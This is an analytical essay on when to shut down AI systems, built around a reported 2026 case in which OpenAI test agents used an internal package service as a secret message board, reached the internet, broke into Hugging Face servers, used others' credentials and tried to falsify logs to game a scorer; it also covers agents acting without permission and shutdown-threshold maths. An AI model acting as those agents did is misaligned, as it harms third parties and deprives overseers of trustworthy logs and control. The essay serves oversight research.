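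OpenAI dates its agents' compromise of Hugging Face's systems to July 11 to 13. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access in under 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI connected it with its own agents on July 20, a week after the attack had ended, and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

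The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 took part in the attack, which Greenblatt (2026) describes as an offshoot of a joint effort to cheat the test. Activity fell after many runs ended early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

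Several signs in this case appear on the think tank's list, including unauthorised access and attempts to falsify records. Together with the harm to another company, they would probably put the case at Level 4. Yet OpenAI could stop the models once it understood what was happening. The main model was an internal research prototype that only a few staff used, so the company could shut it down without cutting off any customers. The same behaviour in a widely used model would have been much harder to contain.

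### When could OpenAI have stopped it?

The trouble began on May 8, about two months before the attack, when an agent in training needed online files that it couldn't open and tried to reach the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. The attempt failed. On May 12, another agent left a note in that service asking for a missing file, and other agents began to use it as a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the service. Around then, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the board.

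A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff investigated and found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. The next day, staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again through another weakness.

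Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response.

The earliest a stop would have been reasonable is May 26. Staff had seen agents on the internet, where they weren't supposed to be, and halting the affected runs would have inconvenienced only researchers. But one team's observation may have looked like a configuration error, and it is easy to overrate a clue in hindsight.

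The case for a stop on June 27 is much stronger. By then staff had an alert, had traced it to a particular test, and had confirmed that agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had authorised. A mistaken stop would have wasted some testing time. The agents were using OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was not one of their assigned targets, so it is not a good defence of the on-call team that hacking tests can be expected to set off alerts about suspicious activity.

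Resuming the tests on July 7 was probably the worse mistake. OpenAI already knew that it had lost administrator-level control of an internal service. It repaired the weaknesses it had found, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board or its importance. Sensible conditions for restarting would have included an explanation of how the agents had coordinated and an independent attempt to get out of the rebuilt environment. Without those conditions, a stop on June 27 might only have delayed the attack.

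In Barrett and colleagues' terms, the sensor worked on June 27, but the controller's picture of events was wrong. OpenAI was also slow to act. On July 19, when agents were breaking further into its own systems, five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first steps to stop the runs. In that time, the agents gained control of an underlying machine and part of OpenAI's cloud environment.

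Under the 30-minute limit that OpenAI has since adopted, teams should pause the activity unless they can conclusively show that a severe alert is false. On June 27, staff asked only whether they had to stop the run. The new rule would have required them to show that it was safe. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it's the company's own estimate about an event it has already studied in detail.

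Outsiders can't fully check this part of the story. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues examined, starting on June 26, and its own handling of the incident was outside their remit. (The wider pauses that followed, and whether the federal AI Kill Switch Act would cover such an incident, come up later.)

### Did the agents exceed their authority?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The evidence for this reading is strong. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. They used other people's credentials. They also researched how to alter the records of their actions, because they wrongly expected the test's automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers.

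The accounts differ on how far this tampering got. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The difference matters because an operator needs trustworthy logs to know when to shut a system down.

On the other reading, the agents did what the test required. Fortune (2026) presents them as simply completing a task, and quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI had told them to attack software, removed some of their safeguards and trained the main model to be highly persistent. It had also given them tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever answered correctly, and 93% of the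 tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for getting round obstacles in ways OpenAI had not intended.

OpenAI believes the agents were looking for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Among other limits on their investigation, Wijk and colleagues had only six days on OpenAI's premises and so many long transcripts that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

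The second reading explains the behaviour well, but it doesn't show that the agents had permission. ExploitGym assigned each agent a target to attack, and Hugging Face was not one. On both readings, the agents were acting outside their limits without OpenAI's knowledge, so the choice between them hardly matters for the decision to stop, but it matters a great deal for the decision to restart. If the agents were doing what their training had rewarded, repairing the network doesn't remove the cause, and another persistent model with an impossible task may well do something similar.

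A second case from 2026 is closer to an escape that hurt no one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked agents to break into a simulated network and gave them live internet access to download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the permitted networks and named several systems as off limits. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, some against real people and organisations. AISI knew of no real-world harm. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI responded by adding monitoring that can flag or stop such actions as they happen and reviewing its tests so that containment doesn't depend on a model's restraint.

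Stopping a run as soon as it leaves its permitted area seems clearly right, even if it has hurt nobody. But a rule that withdrew the whole model each time would soon have shut down most frontier models, since The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Such a rule would also give companies a reason not to look for incidents or disclose them. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that worries about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected some of their judgements in drafting.

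Treating each incident as minor is still risky. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. OpenAI could reconstruct much of what happened because the agents had written down their reasoning, often very openly, but the next system may not do the same.

### What rate of bad behaviour should bar a system from running?

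In September 2026, AISI published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, carried out supply-chain attacks without being asked to. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, completed an attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

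By contrast, OpenAI reports in its safety documentation that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. This and the earlier evidence could both be right, because a model may behave better in ordinary work and worse in the unusual situations where an attack would help it finish a task. An average over ordinary work would then hide the problem that matters most for a shutdown.

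It would be a mistake to treat Sol's 6.3% as an acceptable baseline, because Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. But neither figure is the chance that a given task in ordinary use will end in an attack. The expected number of attacks per day is roughly

*N* × *s* × *r* × *f*,

where *N* is the number of tasks per day, *s* is the share of tasks that resemble the test, *r* is the rate found in the test, and *f* is the share of attacks that get past the safeguards.

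Suppose a model carries out a million tasks a day and one in 100,000 resembles AISI's simulation. That makes ten risky situations a day. Without safeguards, Astra's rate would produce about three attacks a day and Sol's more than four a week. If safeguards stopped 99% of them, Astra would still complete an attack about every 34 days and Sol about every 159 days. The values of *N*, *s* and *f* are invented, but they show that a model with the lower rate could do serious damage if enough people used it.

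Low attack rates are also hard to prove. A tester needs about 3/*p* runs without an attack to be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The Hugging Face incident undermines the first assumption, because agents that discovered a way out shared it with hundreds of others. On the second, OpenAI concedes that its results for Astra are less informative because models can be aware that they are being evaluated.

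The kind of misbehaviour should count as well as the rate. Socket, a software security company, notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that in outside evaluations Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without receiving it. Even a low rate of this should bar a system from work in which human approval is the main safeguard.

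These rates are high enough to rule out some ways of running a model, though no single percentage can settle whether it may run at all. Neither Astra nor Sol should have unsupervised internet access and working credentials with its safeguards off. Either could reasonably run in a sealed simulation, where an attack reaches nobody, or behind safeguards whose failure rate someone outside the company has measured. OpenAI found that the standing instructions and software used in its public products can cut attacks on infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If the same reduction applied to Astra in AISI's simulation, its attack rate would fall from 29.2% to about 0.3%, or three attacks in every thousand such situations. That would still be too many for an agent with access to software that millions of people install.

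## Could there be too many AI systems running, and would that justify shutting some down?

Using the invented figures from earlier, Astra would complete about eleven attacks a year if it ran a million tasks a day with its safeguards in place. A developer willing to accept only one attack a year would have to limit the model to roughly 94,000 tasks a day. The developer could exceed that limit within weeks by running more copies of the same model.

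Very little has been written about whether there could be too many AI systems. The fullest discussions are philosophical and concern minds that may never exist, while most of the actual limits appear in technical manuals. Neither the discussions nor the manuals include a number above which there would be too many systems.

### How fast the number can grow

Even a fast-growing human population takes about two decades to double because children need years to grow up, but a new instance of a model starts with everything the model learned in training. Copying one terabyte of weights to new machines takes under two minutes over a link that carries ten gigabytes a second. Machines that already hold the weights can start new instances even faster, since many instances can share one loaded set while each works on its own text. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) argues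 that digital minds could multiply exponentially or faster until they ran into some other constraint. For now that constraint is hardware, and the instances can earn money to pay for more of it.

Take a company with 100,000 chips. Its model is too large for one chip, so the company spreads it over groups of eight, and each group can run 100 instances at once. With *C* chips, *g* chips in a group and *k* instances per group, the number of instances is

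*N* = (*C* / *g*) × *k* = (100,000 / 8) × 100 = 1,250,000.

The table shows what happens when the company doubles its hardware or its efficiency, assuming that each chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt.

| Change | Chips | Instances per group | Instances running | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 100 | 1.25 million | 100 megawatts |
| Twice the hardware | 200,000 | 100 | 2.5 million | 200 megawatts |
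| Twice the efficiency | 100,000 | 200 | 2.5 million | 100 megawatts |
| Both | 200,000 | 200 | 5 million | 200 megawatts |

Buying and installing more hardware takes months, and outsiders can see a data centre being built. But better software could double efficiency overnight without anyone outside the company noticing.

According to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. A company that tripled its spending while costs fell thirteenfold could buy 39 times as much work of the same quality after a year, which would turn 1.25 million instances into almost 49 million. Real growth will probably be much slower, because companies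 use much of the gain to train and run more capable models. The cost figure also comes from five benchmarks in maths, science and games, and may not hold for long office tasks.

The number of instances running is a poor measure of how much work they do. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, tried to measure the work instead, counting only tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 could already do. They estimated that the model produced about 19 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. A person thinking for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to some 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used far more tokens than that on software tasks that would take a person a full working day, and dividing the daily total by those higher figures gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million,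 with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Comparing the hardware's computing power with that of a human brain gives about 100,000. A legal cap of one million "AI workers" could therefore leave OpenAI well under the limit or far over it, depending on how the workers are counted.

### Reasons for calling a population too large

The most practical worry is that there may be more agents than people can oversee. Anthropic published figures on this in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked about 21,000 actions, or one in 47,000 of its more than a billion decisions.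 A second system reviews the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a human.

People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and software handles the rest. If Anthropic doubled its agents and the flags doubled too, staff still reading 50 a week would see one in 4,000. This might be fine if the monitors are accurate, but a low rate of blocked actions can mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss things. The company could check by planting forbidden actions and counting how many the monitors catch. A reasonable limit would be the largest number of agents at which someone has run this test and found the results good enough.

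Unauthorised copying is a different problem, because even one copy may be too many. A thief, or an agent with stolen credentials, could start instances on hardware that the developer doesn't control. Each extra copy makes it less likely that all of them can be stopped. If each copy has an independent 99% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping all of them is about 90% for ten copies and less than 1% for 500. Any copy left running with enough hardware could restart the others.

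AI systems also use electricity and chips that other people need. This is a good reason to limit computing power, but not to limit the number of instances, because doubling efficiency in the table doubles that number without using more electricity. A region that is short of power should ration it and let each company decide how many instances to run with its share.

Some dangers appear only when many instances act together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Agents can cause trouble together without communicating. If thousands of purchasing agents with the same weights read the same report of a drug shortage, they may all order extra stock at once. Each order would be sensible on its own, but together they could empty the warehouses.

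Joint behaviour is hard to monitor because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. A group of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,200 agents make about 719,000 pairs and 30,000 make about 450 million. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026), Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch both immediate threats and behaviour that develops gradually across several agents. Closing the channels between agents may do more good than reducing their number, since 30,000 isolated agents could well be safer than 300 with a shared message board.

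### If AI systems had moral or political standing

The number of AI systems would matter in another way if they had interests that counted for their own sake, or a right to vote. In their argument, Shulman and Bostrom assume that some future digital minds will have moral status at least equal to humans'.

A country of 100 million people could pay each of them a basic income of $20,000 a year for $2 trillion. If a company then created 900 million digital minds with an equal claim, the same budget would pay $2,000 each, which might keep a digital mind running but would not keep a person alive. Sharing the money according to how much good it does would be even worse for humans, because the cost of supporting a person for a day might run a digital mind for a year. The digital minds would also have 90% of the votes, enough to control taxes and property law.

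Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the country would need to favour humans over minds of equal moral status, restrict the reproduction of digital minds, or do some of both. Favouring humans looks uncomfortably like forms of discrimination that most people now condemn. Restricting reproduction would violate a basic liberty if a government did it to people.

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on reproduction with a thought experiment. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict births before their welfare systems went bankrupt. They might require parents to post a bond that covered the child's needs, or issue permits under a quota. People who could duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with their duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with these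 abilities, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) very tentatively suggest adapting reproductive freedom for AI systems with superhuman abilities to reproduce, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the free speech of billionaires. They are just as tentative in proposing rules against creating minds whose lives would go badly, since a company or state may lack the sympathy that a parent has for a child.

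These arguments support limiting the creation of minds but give little support to ending minds that already exist. A society that limited births would still forbid killing children born over the limit. Shulman and Bostrom worry that economic incentives will favor deleting minds, because a company can immediately replace a deleted mind with a newer one that earns more on the same hardware. This could produce enormous numbers of short lives. If Shulman and Bostrom are right about moral status, shutting down instances to reduce the population would add to this harm.

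Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about software copies of human minds, opposes strong limits on the reproduction of digital minds. He believes that the world's dominant culture is drifting into dysfunction because it has too little variety and competition. He predicts that world population will fall within a few decades and that innovation will then pause for a long time. In his view, digital minds that multiplied freely in a competitive economy could restore the pressure that weeds out bad ways of living. He thinks strict control of their numbers and values would prevent this and looks a lot like slavery.

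The main weakness of this argument is that competition rewards whatever spreads fastest, which need not be worth having. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution would let whatever reproduces best in the very short run override the values of existing governments and voters. Competition could also drive wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which might be too little for a person to live on. Hanson replies that people who fear such a future underestimate how badly the present culture is failing. Even if he is right, there is a strong reason to begin with limits on reproduction, because a government can relax them later but would struggle to reduce a population of billions of AI systems that had the vote.

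None of this applies directly to today's agents, because Anthropic decides how many it runs and the agents don't vote or claim a basic income.

### Limits set in advance

Companies that host agents already limit how many they run, but mostly for commercial reasons. One Google Cloud product allows at most 100 agents per app. Google Cloud's *Agent quotas* sets a maximum of 10 agents per free project per region, and customers can request changes to most of the quotas. LiveKit's *Can you increase agent deployment limits*, a guide from a company that hosts customer-facing agents, justifies its fixed ceiling by the cost of keeping idle agents ready and the need for reliable service. The guide also explains how to serve many clients through one agent, so the ceiling limits the number of agents but not the work they do.

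The laws and bills compared earlier use deaths, financial losses and kinds of conduct as triggers, not the number of running instances. Among the safety proposals described so far, O'Brien and colleagues' cap on prompts or applications is the closest to a limit on instances. Anthropic's figure of 30,000 is a count and does not set a limit.

*Concurrency & Quota*, the manual for KubeOpenCode, a tool that runs coding agents, describes how an operator can limit the number of tasks running at once. If the limit is three, a fourth task waits in a queue until one of the others finishes, so nobody has to stop work in progress. A separate setting prevents sudden bursts by limiting how many tasks can start within a given period.

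Agents that can start other agents also need a limit on the number of layers. If each agent starts ten others, one agent with three layers below it makes a total of 1,111 agents, and a fourth layer raises this to 11,111. Google Cloud's *Quotas and limits* lists the number of layers as a system limit, which customers generally can't change.

Registration would record a responsible person, a purpose and a list of accounts for every instance. An operator could then count its instances and find the ones nobody needs any more, though registration wouldn't reduce their number by itself.

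An expiry date ends an instance at a set time unless somebody renews it. Without renewals, the number running can't exceed the number started per hour multiplied by the hours each may run. A company that starts 1,000 agents an hour and lets each run for 24 hours will have at most 24,000. If it stops starting new ones, all of them will be gone a day later without anyone having to choose which to shut down. The danger is that renewal becomes automatic, or that an agent expires halfway through a batch of payments. The agent's credentials should therefore expire too, and the expiry process should leave time for someone to finish or cancel its work.

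A thief who runs a stolen model will ignore all these measures, so the only remedy for unauthorised copies is to find them and shut them down.

### Which instances should stop?

A large number of AI systems is not in itself a reason to stop any that are running safely, but an operator may suddenly have more agents than it can oversee. Suppose a company has 30,000 agents and part of its monitoring system fails, leaving it able to check only 10,000. It should first stop launching new agents. If most tasks take less than an hour, the number of agents will soon fall as they finish, and the company can hold the remaining agents' actions in a queue until then. If the tasks take days, the company has to choose 20,000 agents to suspend.

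Instances with identical weights are equally trustworthy by nature, but they differ in their tasks, their access, what they have read and who is watching them. When the problem is oversight, it makes sense to start by shutting down agents nobody is responsible for, then those whose access could do the most damage. Agents doing something dangerous to interrupt should stop last, and a person should watch them until they do. Choosing at random would be quick and hard to manipulate, but it would be as likely to stop an agent ordering medicine for a hospital as one running a routine test.

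When agents have been acting together, stopping a few probably won't be enough, because the others may hold the same information and can carry on. The operator should stop the whole connected group and close the channel they used to coordinate.

The choice would be much harder if instances had moral standing. In *Ems Like Alters*, Hanson predicts that groups of closely related software minds would come to treat ending individual copies lightly if this made the group more productive. Even if that attitude spread, it wouldn't necessarily be right. If copies had equal claims to keep running, a lottery would be fairer than ending the least profitable ones.

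The operator could also avoid making the loss permanent. For the most advanced current systems, Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the full state of each instance when it ends, and they think it may be reasonable to spend around 0.1% of the cost of running the AI on this. The operator could then reduce the population by suspending instances, and restart them once it had the staff and monitoring to oversee them.

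## How should the threshold for shutdown be set?

An operator that can suspend its agents and restart them later still has to decide how much evidence to require before suspending them. Waiting for proof may let a dangerous system do great damage, but acting on every odd reading will repeatedly shut down systems that would have done no harm. A short calculation shows how to weigh these two mistakes against each other.

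### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that a system is dangerous, *L* the loss if it is dangerous and keeps running, and *C* the cost of a false shutdown, meaning the cost of stopping a system that would have done no serious harm. If the operator leaves the system on, the expected loss is *pL*. If the operator stops it, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*, because the stop is a mistake only if the system is safe. The operator should therefore stop the system when

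*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the threshold is

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a false shutdown would cost $50 million in lost business and disruption, and a dangerous system would do $10 billion of damage. The threshold is then 50 / (50 + 10,000), or about a 0.5% chance that the system is dangerous. An operator who thought a system 99% likely to be safe should still suspend it, because the possible loss is 200 times the cost of a false shutdown. If the two amounts were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

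*L* should include only the loss that stopping would prevent, so in the earlier payments example it excludes the 250 payments the bank had already accepted. *C* depends on how long the system stays off. If staff can check a warning in an hour, *C* is the cost of an hour's outage.

### Why most alarms can be false and still worth obeying

The operator rarely knows *p* directly and has to work it out from warnings. Suppose a monitoring tool catches 99% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones, and that one system in 10,000 is dangerous. Among a million systems, 100 are dangerous, and the alarm goes off for 99 of them. It also goes off for 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. The probability that a flagged system is dangerous is

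*p* = 99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%.

About 99 alarms in 100 are false. But the 0.98% chance that an alarm is correct is above the 0.5% threshold, so the operator should suspend every system that sets off the alarm. For each dangerous system the operator suspends, it will also suspend 101 safe ones at a cost of about $5 billion, and it will prevent a loss of $10 billion.

A high share of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that a threshold is too low, but it will look like strong evidence to anyone who has to deal with the false alarms. With this tool, there is about a 61% chance that 50 alarms in a row will all be false, and a company that had made 50 mistaken suspensions and no correct ones would be under great pressure to change its policy.

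A second test of the same accuracy raises *p* to about 50% if it also flags the system, and returns *p* to one in 10,000 if it clears it. These figures hold only if the tests' errors are independent. Two monitors that read the same falsified log would probably both miss the problem.

### Restricting before suspending

Suppose the operator has a third option, a restriction such as cutting off the system's internet access, which costs $2 million if the system is safe and averts 90% of the loss if it is dangerous. The expected loss under the restriction is (1 − *p*) × $2 million + *p* × $1 billion.

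Restricting is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 2 / (2 + 9,000), or about 0.02%. Suspending costs a further $48 million if the system is safe and averts the remaining $1 billion loss if it is dangerous, so it is better than restricting only when *p* is above 48 / (48 + 1,000), or about 4.6%. The table gives the expected loss from each choice.

| Evidence | Probability of danger | Leave running | Restrict | Suspend |
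|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.01% | $1 million | $2.1 million | $50 million |
| One alarm | 0.98% | $98 million | $12 million | $50 million |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | $5 billion | $500 million | $25 million |

After one alarm, the operator should now restrict the system, whereas before it should have suspended it. The system is as dangerous as it was, but the threshold for suspension has risen about ninefold because a less disruptive measure now removes most of the danger. A given system therefore has no single correct threshold for shutdown. An operator that has prepared no restrictions must shut the system down on weaker evidence than one that has prepared good ones.

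The result depends heavily on the assumption that the restriction would avert 90% of the loss. If it averted only half, the threshold for suspension would be about 0.95%, and a single alarm would again be enough. OpenAI's repairs in July 2026 kept its agents off the internet for only about a day.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Nobody knows what share of AI systems is dangerous, and an expert's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the share is one in 100,000, an alarm raises *p* to only 0.1%, and the operator should leave the system running if the restriction is unavailable. If the share is one in 1,000, an alarm raises *p* to 9%, and the operator should suspend the system even if the restriction is available.

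*L* is just as uncertain, and if it is very large, the operator would need evidence of safety before running a system at all. If a dangerous system could do $10 trillion of damage, the threshold for suspension, with no restriction available, would be about 0.0005%. The starting probability of 0.01% is twenty times higher, so the operator could run only systems that the monitoring tool had cleared, for which *p* is about one in a million. Requiring such evidence seems right for the worst dangers, but nobody can estimate probabilities this small for a new kind of system. The calculation can therefore shift the burden of proof to the developer, but it can't establish when the developer has met it.

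Staff who have investigated a hundred false alarms will probably also look less carefully at the next one. If they came to ignore half of all alarms, a tool that catches 99% of dangerous systems would lead to action on fewer than 50% of them. Restrictions help here too, because a mistake that costs $2 million discredits the alarm less than one that costs $50 million.

Finally, a developer that must suspend its system at 0.5% has a strong reason to produce an estimate of 0.4%.

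### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The 0.5% in the example is a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be, such as "no more than a 0.5% chance of $10 billion in damage". AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are abilities that oblige them to add safeguards or stop, such as being "able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the two in detail. It also discusses compute thresholds, which are based on the number of calculations used to train a model, but recommends them only for picking out models for closer inspection.

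Their main argument for risk thresholds is that risk is what people want to limit. Harm depends on a model's abilities, but also on how many people want to misuse it and how well everyone else can defend themselves. A developer that asks only whether a model could help cause a disaster may hold back one that is very unlikely to do so.

Risk thresholds also put different dangers into the same units. Without them, a company might unknowingly accept far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates alone could correct this, but estimates don't oblige anyone to act. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the estimate, that the risk is acceptable. A regulator that limits risk can let companies find the cheapest way to stay within the limit, so the rule doesn't have to change whenever safety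 methods improve.

The strongest objection is that the estimates are poor, because there have been few incidents to learn from and rare disasters are especially hard to predict. Knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do and governments know more about who might attack. Another objection is that general-purpose AI, like electricity, has too many consequences for its maker to foresee. Koessler and colleagues answer that courts already limit which consequences a person is responsible for, and a threshold could do the same. For example, it might count harm done by criminals who use the model but exclude job losses it causes.

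Setting a threshold also means deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when the odds are unknown. Companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, usually without stating them, so the need to make them is a stronger reason to debate them publicly than to reject thresholds.

The incentive to underestimate is harder to deal with. Koessler and colleagues suggest having outside assessors each judge only one step of a possible disaster, so that none can easily steer the total. But small biases multiply. If a biological attack takes five steps and each has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. If every assessor lowers the figure to 30%, the estimate falls to about 0.24%, below the threshold in the example. Regulators would probably have to make their own estimates as well.

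A developer can also exploit the way a threshold defines risk. US rules for rocket launches used to set a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers, and now set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. Under separate limits, a developer could take more total risk by dividing one danger into several, which a combined limit prevents.

The choice of baseline gives a developer similar freedom. For dangers that exist without AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the increase in risk a model causes, called its marginal risk. This suits a shutdown decision, since *L* also leaves out harm that would happen anyway. But if each company measures the increase against what its competitors are about to release, all of them can behave recklessly because they expect the others to. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers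 still use different baselines.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. A developer would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model could cause harm, and use this to work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Those abilities become the capability thresholds, which the developer mainly relies on because it can test for the abilities. If the model crosses the risk threshold itself, the developer might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

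This is a sensible compromise for deciding whether to release a model. It is less useful for deciding whether to stop one that is already running, since the model's abilities may be much the same as when the developer approved it. OpenAI already knew that its agents could hack, and its reason to stop them on June 27, 2026 was what they were doing on its network. For a running system, thresholds should be based on behaviour and safeguard failures, and developers should use capability tests to decide how low to set them.

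Progress towards numerical limits has been slow. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing AI thresholds as largely qualitative and cites "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon as a phrase too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 16% on setting a risk tolerance. The developer defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no maximum probability for it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes building estimates with Bayesian networks, diagrams that link events by their probabilities. Critics could then see which of the guesses behind an estimate to dispute, though the diagram wouldn't make those guesses correct.

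Other industries have had numerical limits for decades. The table gives some that Koessler and colleagues collected.

| Activity and harm | Limit |
|---|---|
| US aviation: a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear plants: death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances: 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
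| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels: 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |
| Dutch nuclear plants: 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths | 1 in 100,000; 1 in 10 million; 1 in a billion a year |

British and Swiss risk limits for the same number of deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, so there is no standard level of acceptable risk for an AI regulator to copy. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from elsewhere, and few have systematically compared costs and benefits.

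The Dutch limits are stricter about large accidents than the basic rule. When *L* is much greater than *C*, a tenfold increase in the loss cuts the threshold *C* / (*C* + *L*) to about a tenth, while the Dutch limit falls to a hundredth. This extra caution is reasonable where a disaster could leave a society unable to recover. A regulator could apply it to AI by giving the largest losses more weight in *L*.

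Several industries also use two risk limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the limits, the operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost far more than they were worth. The worked example has a similar middle zone, between 0.02% and 4.6%, where the operator should restrict the system but not suspend it.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

US stock exchanges have had an automatic stop, called a circuit breaker, since 1988. Under the current rules, all trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. (The shorter halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.)

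The exchanges arrived at these figures by trial and error, as the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) recounts. The first triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow Jones index, which in 1988 meant 12% and 19%. The exchanges later raised the first trigger to 350 points, but the index had grown so much that a fall of only 4.54% halted trading in October 1997. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and the consensus afterwards was that the halt had been unnecessary. The exchanges then changed the triggers to falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. In May 2010 the Dow dropped about 9% within minutes and recovered without reaching the lowest trigger, so the exchanges reduced the percentages.

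AI thresholds could drift in the same way. A rule to suspend a model after ten flagged actions a day becomes stricter every time the operator adds agents, even if each agent behaves as well as before. A threshold set as a rate, such as flags per million actions, avoids this, although a limit on total harm may still need a fixed number.

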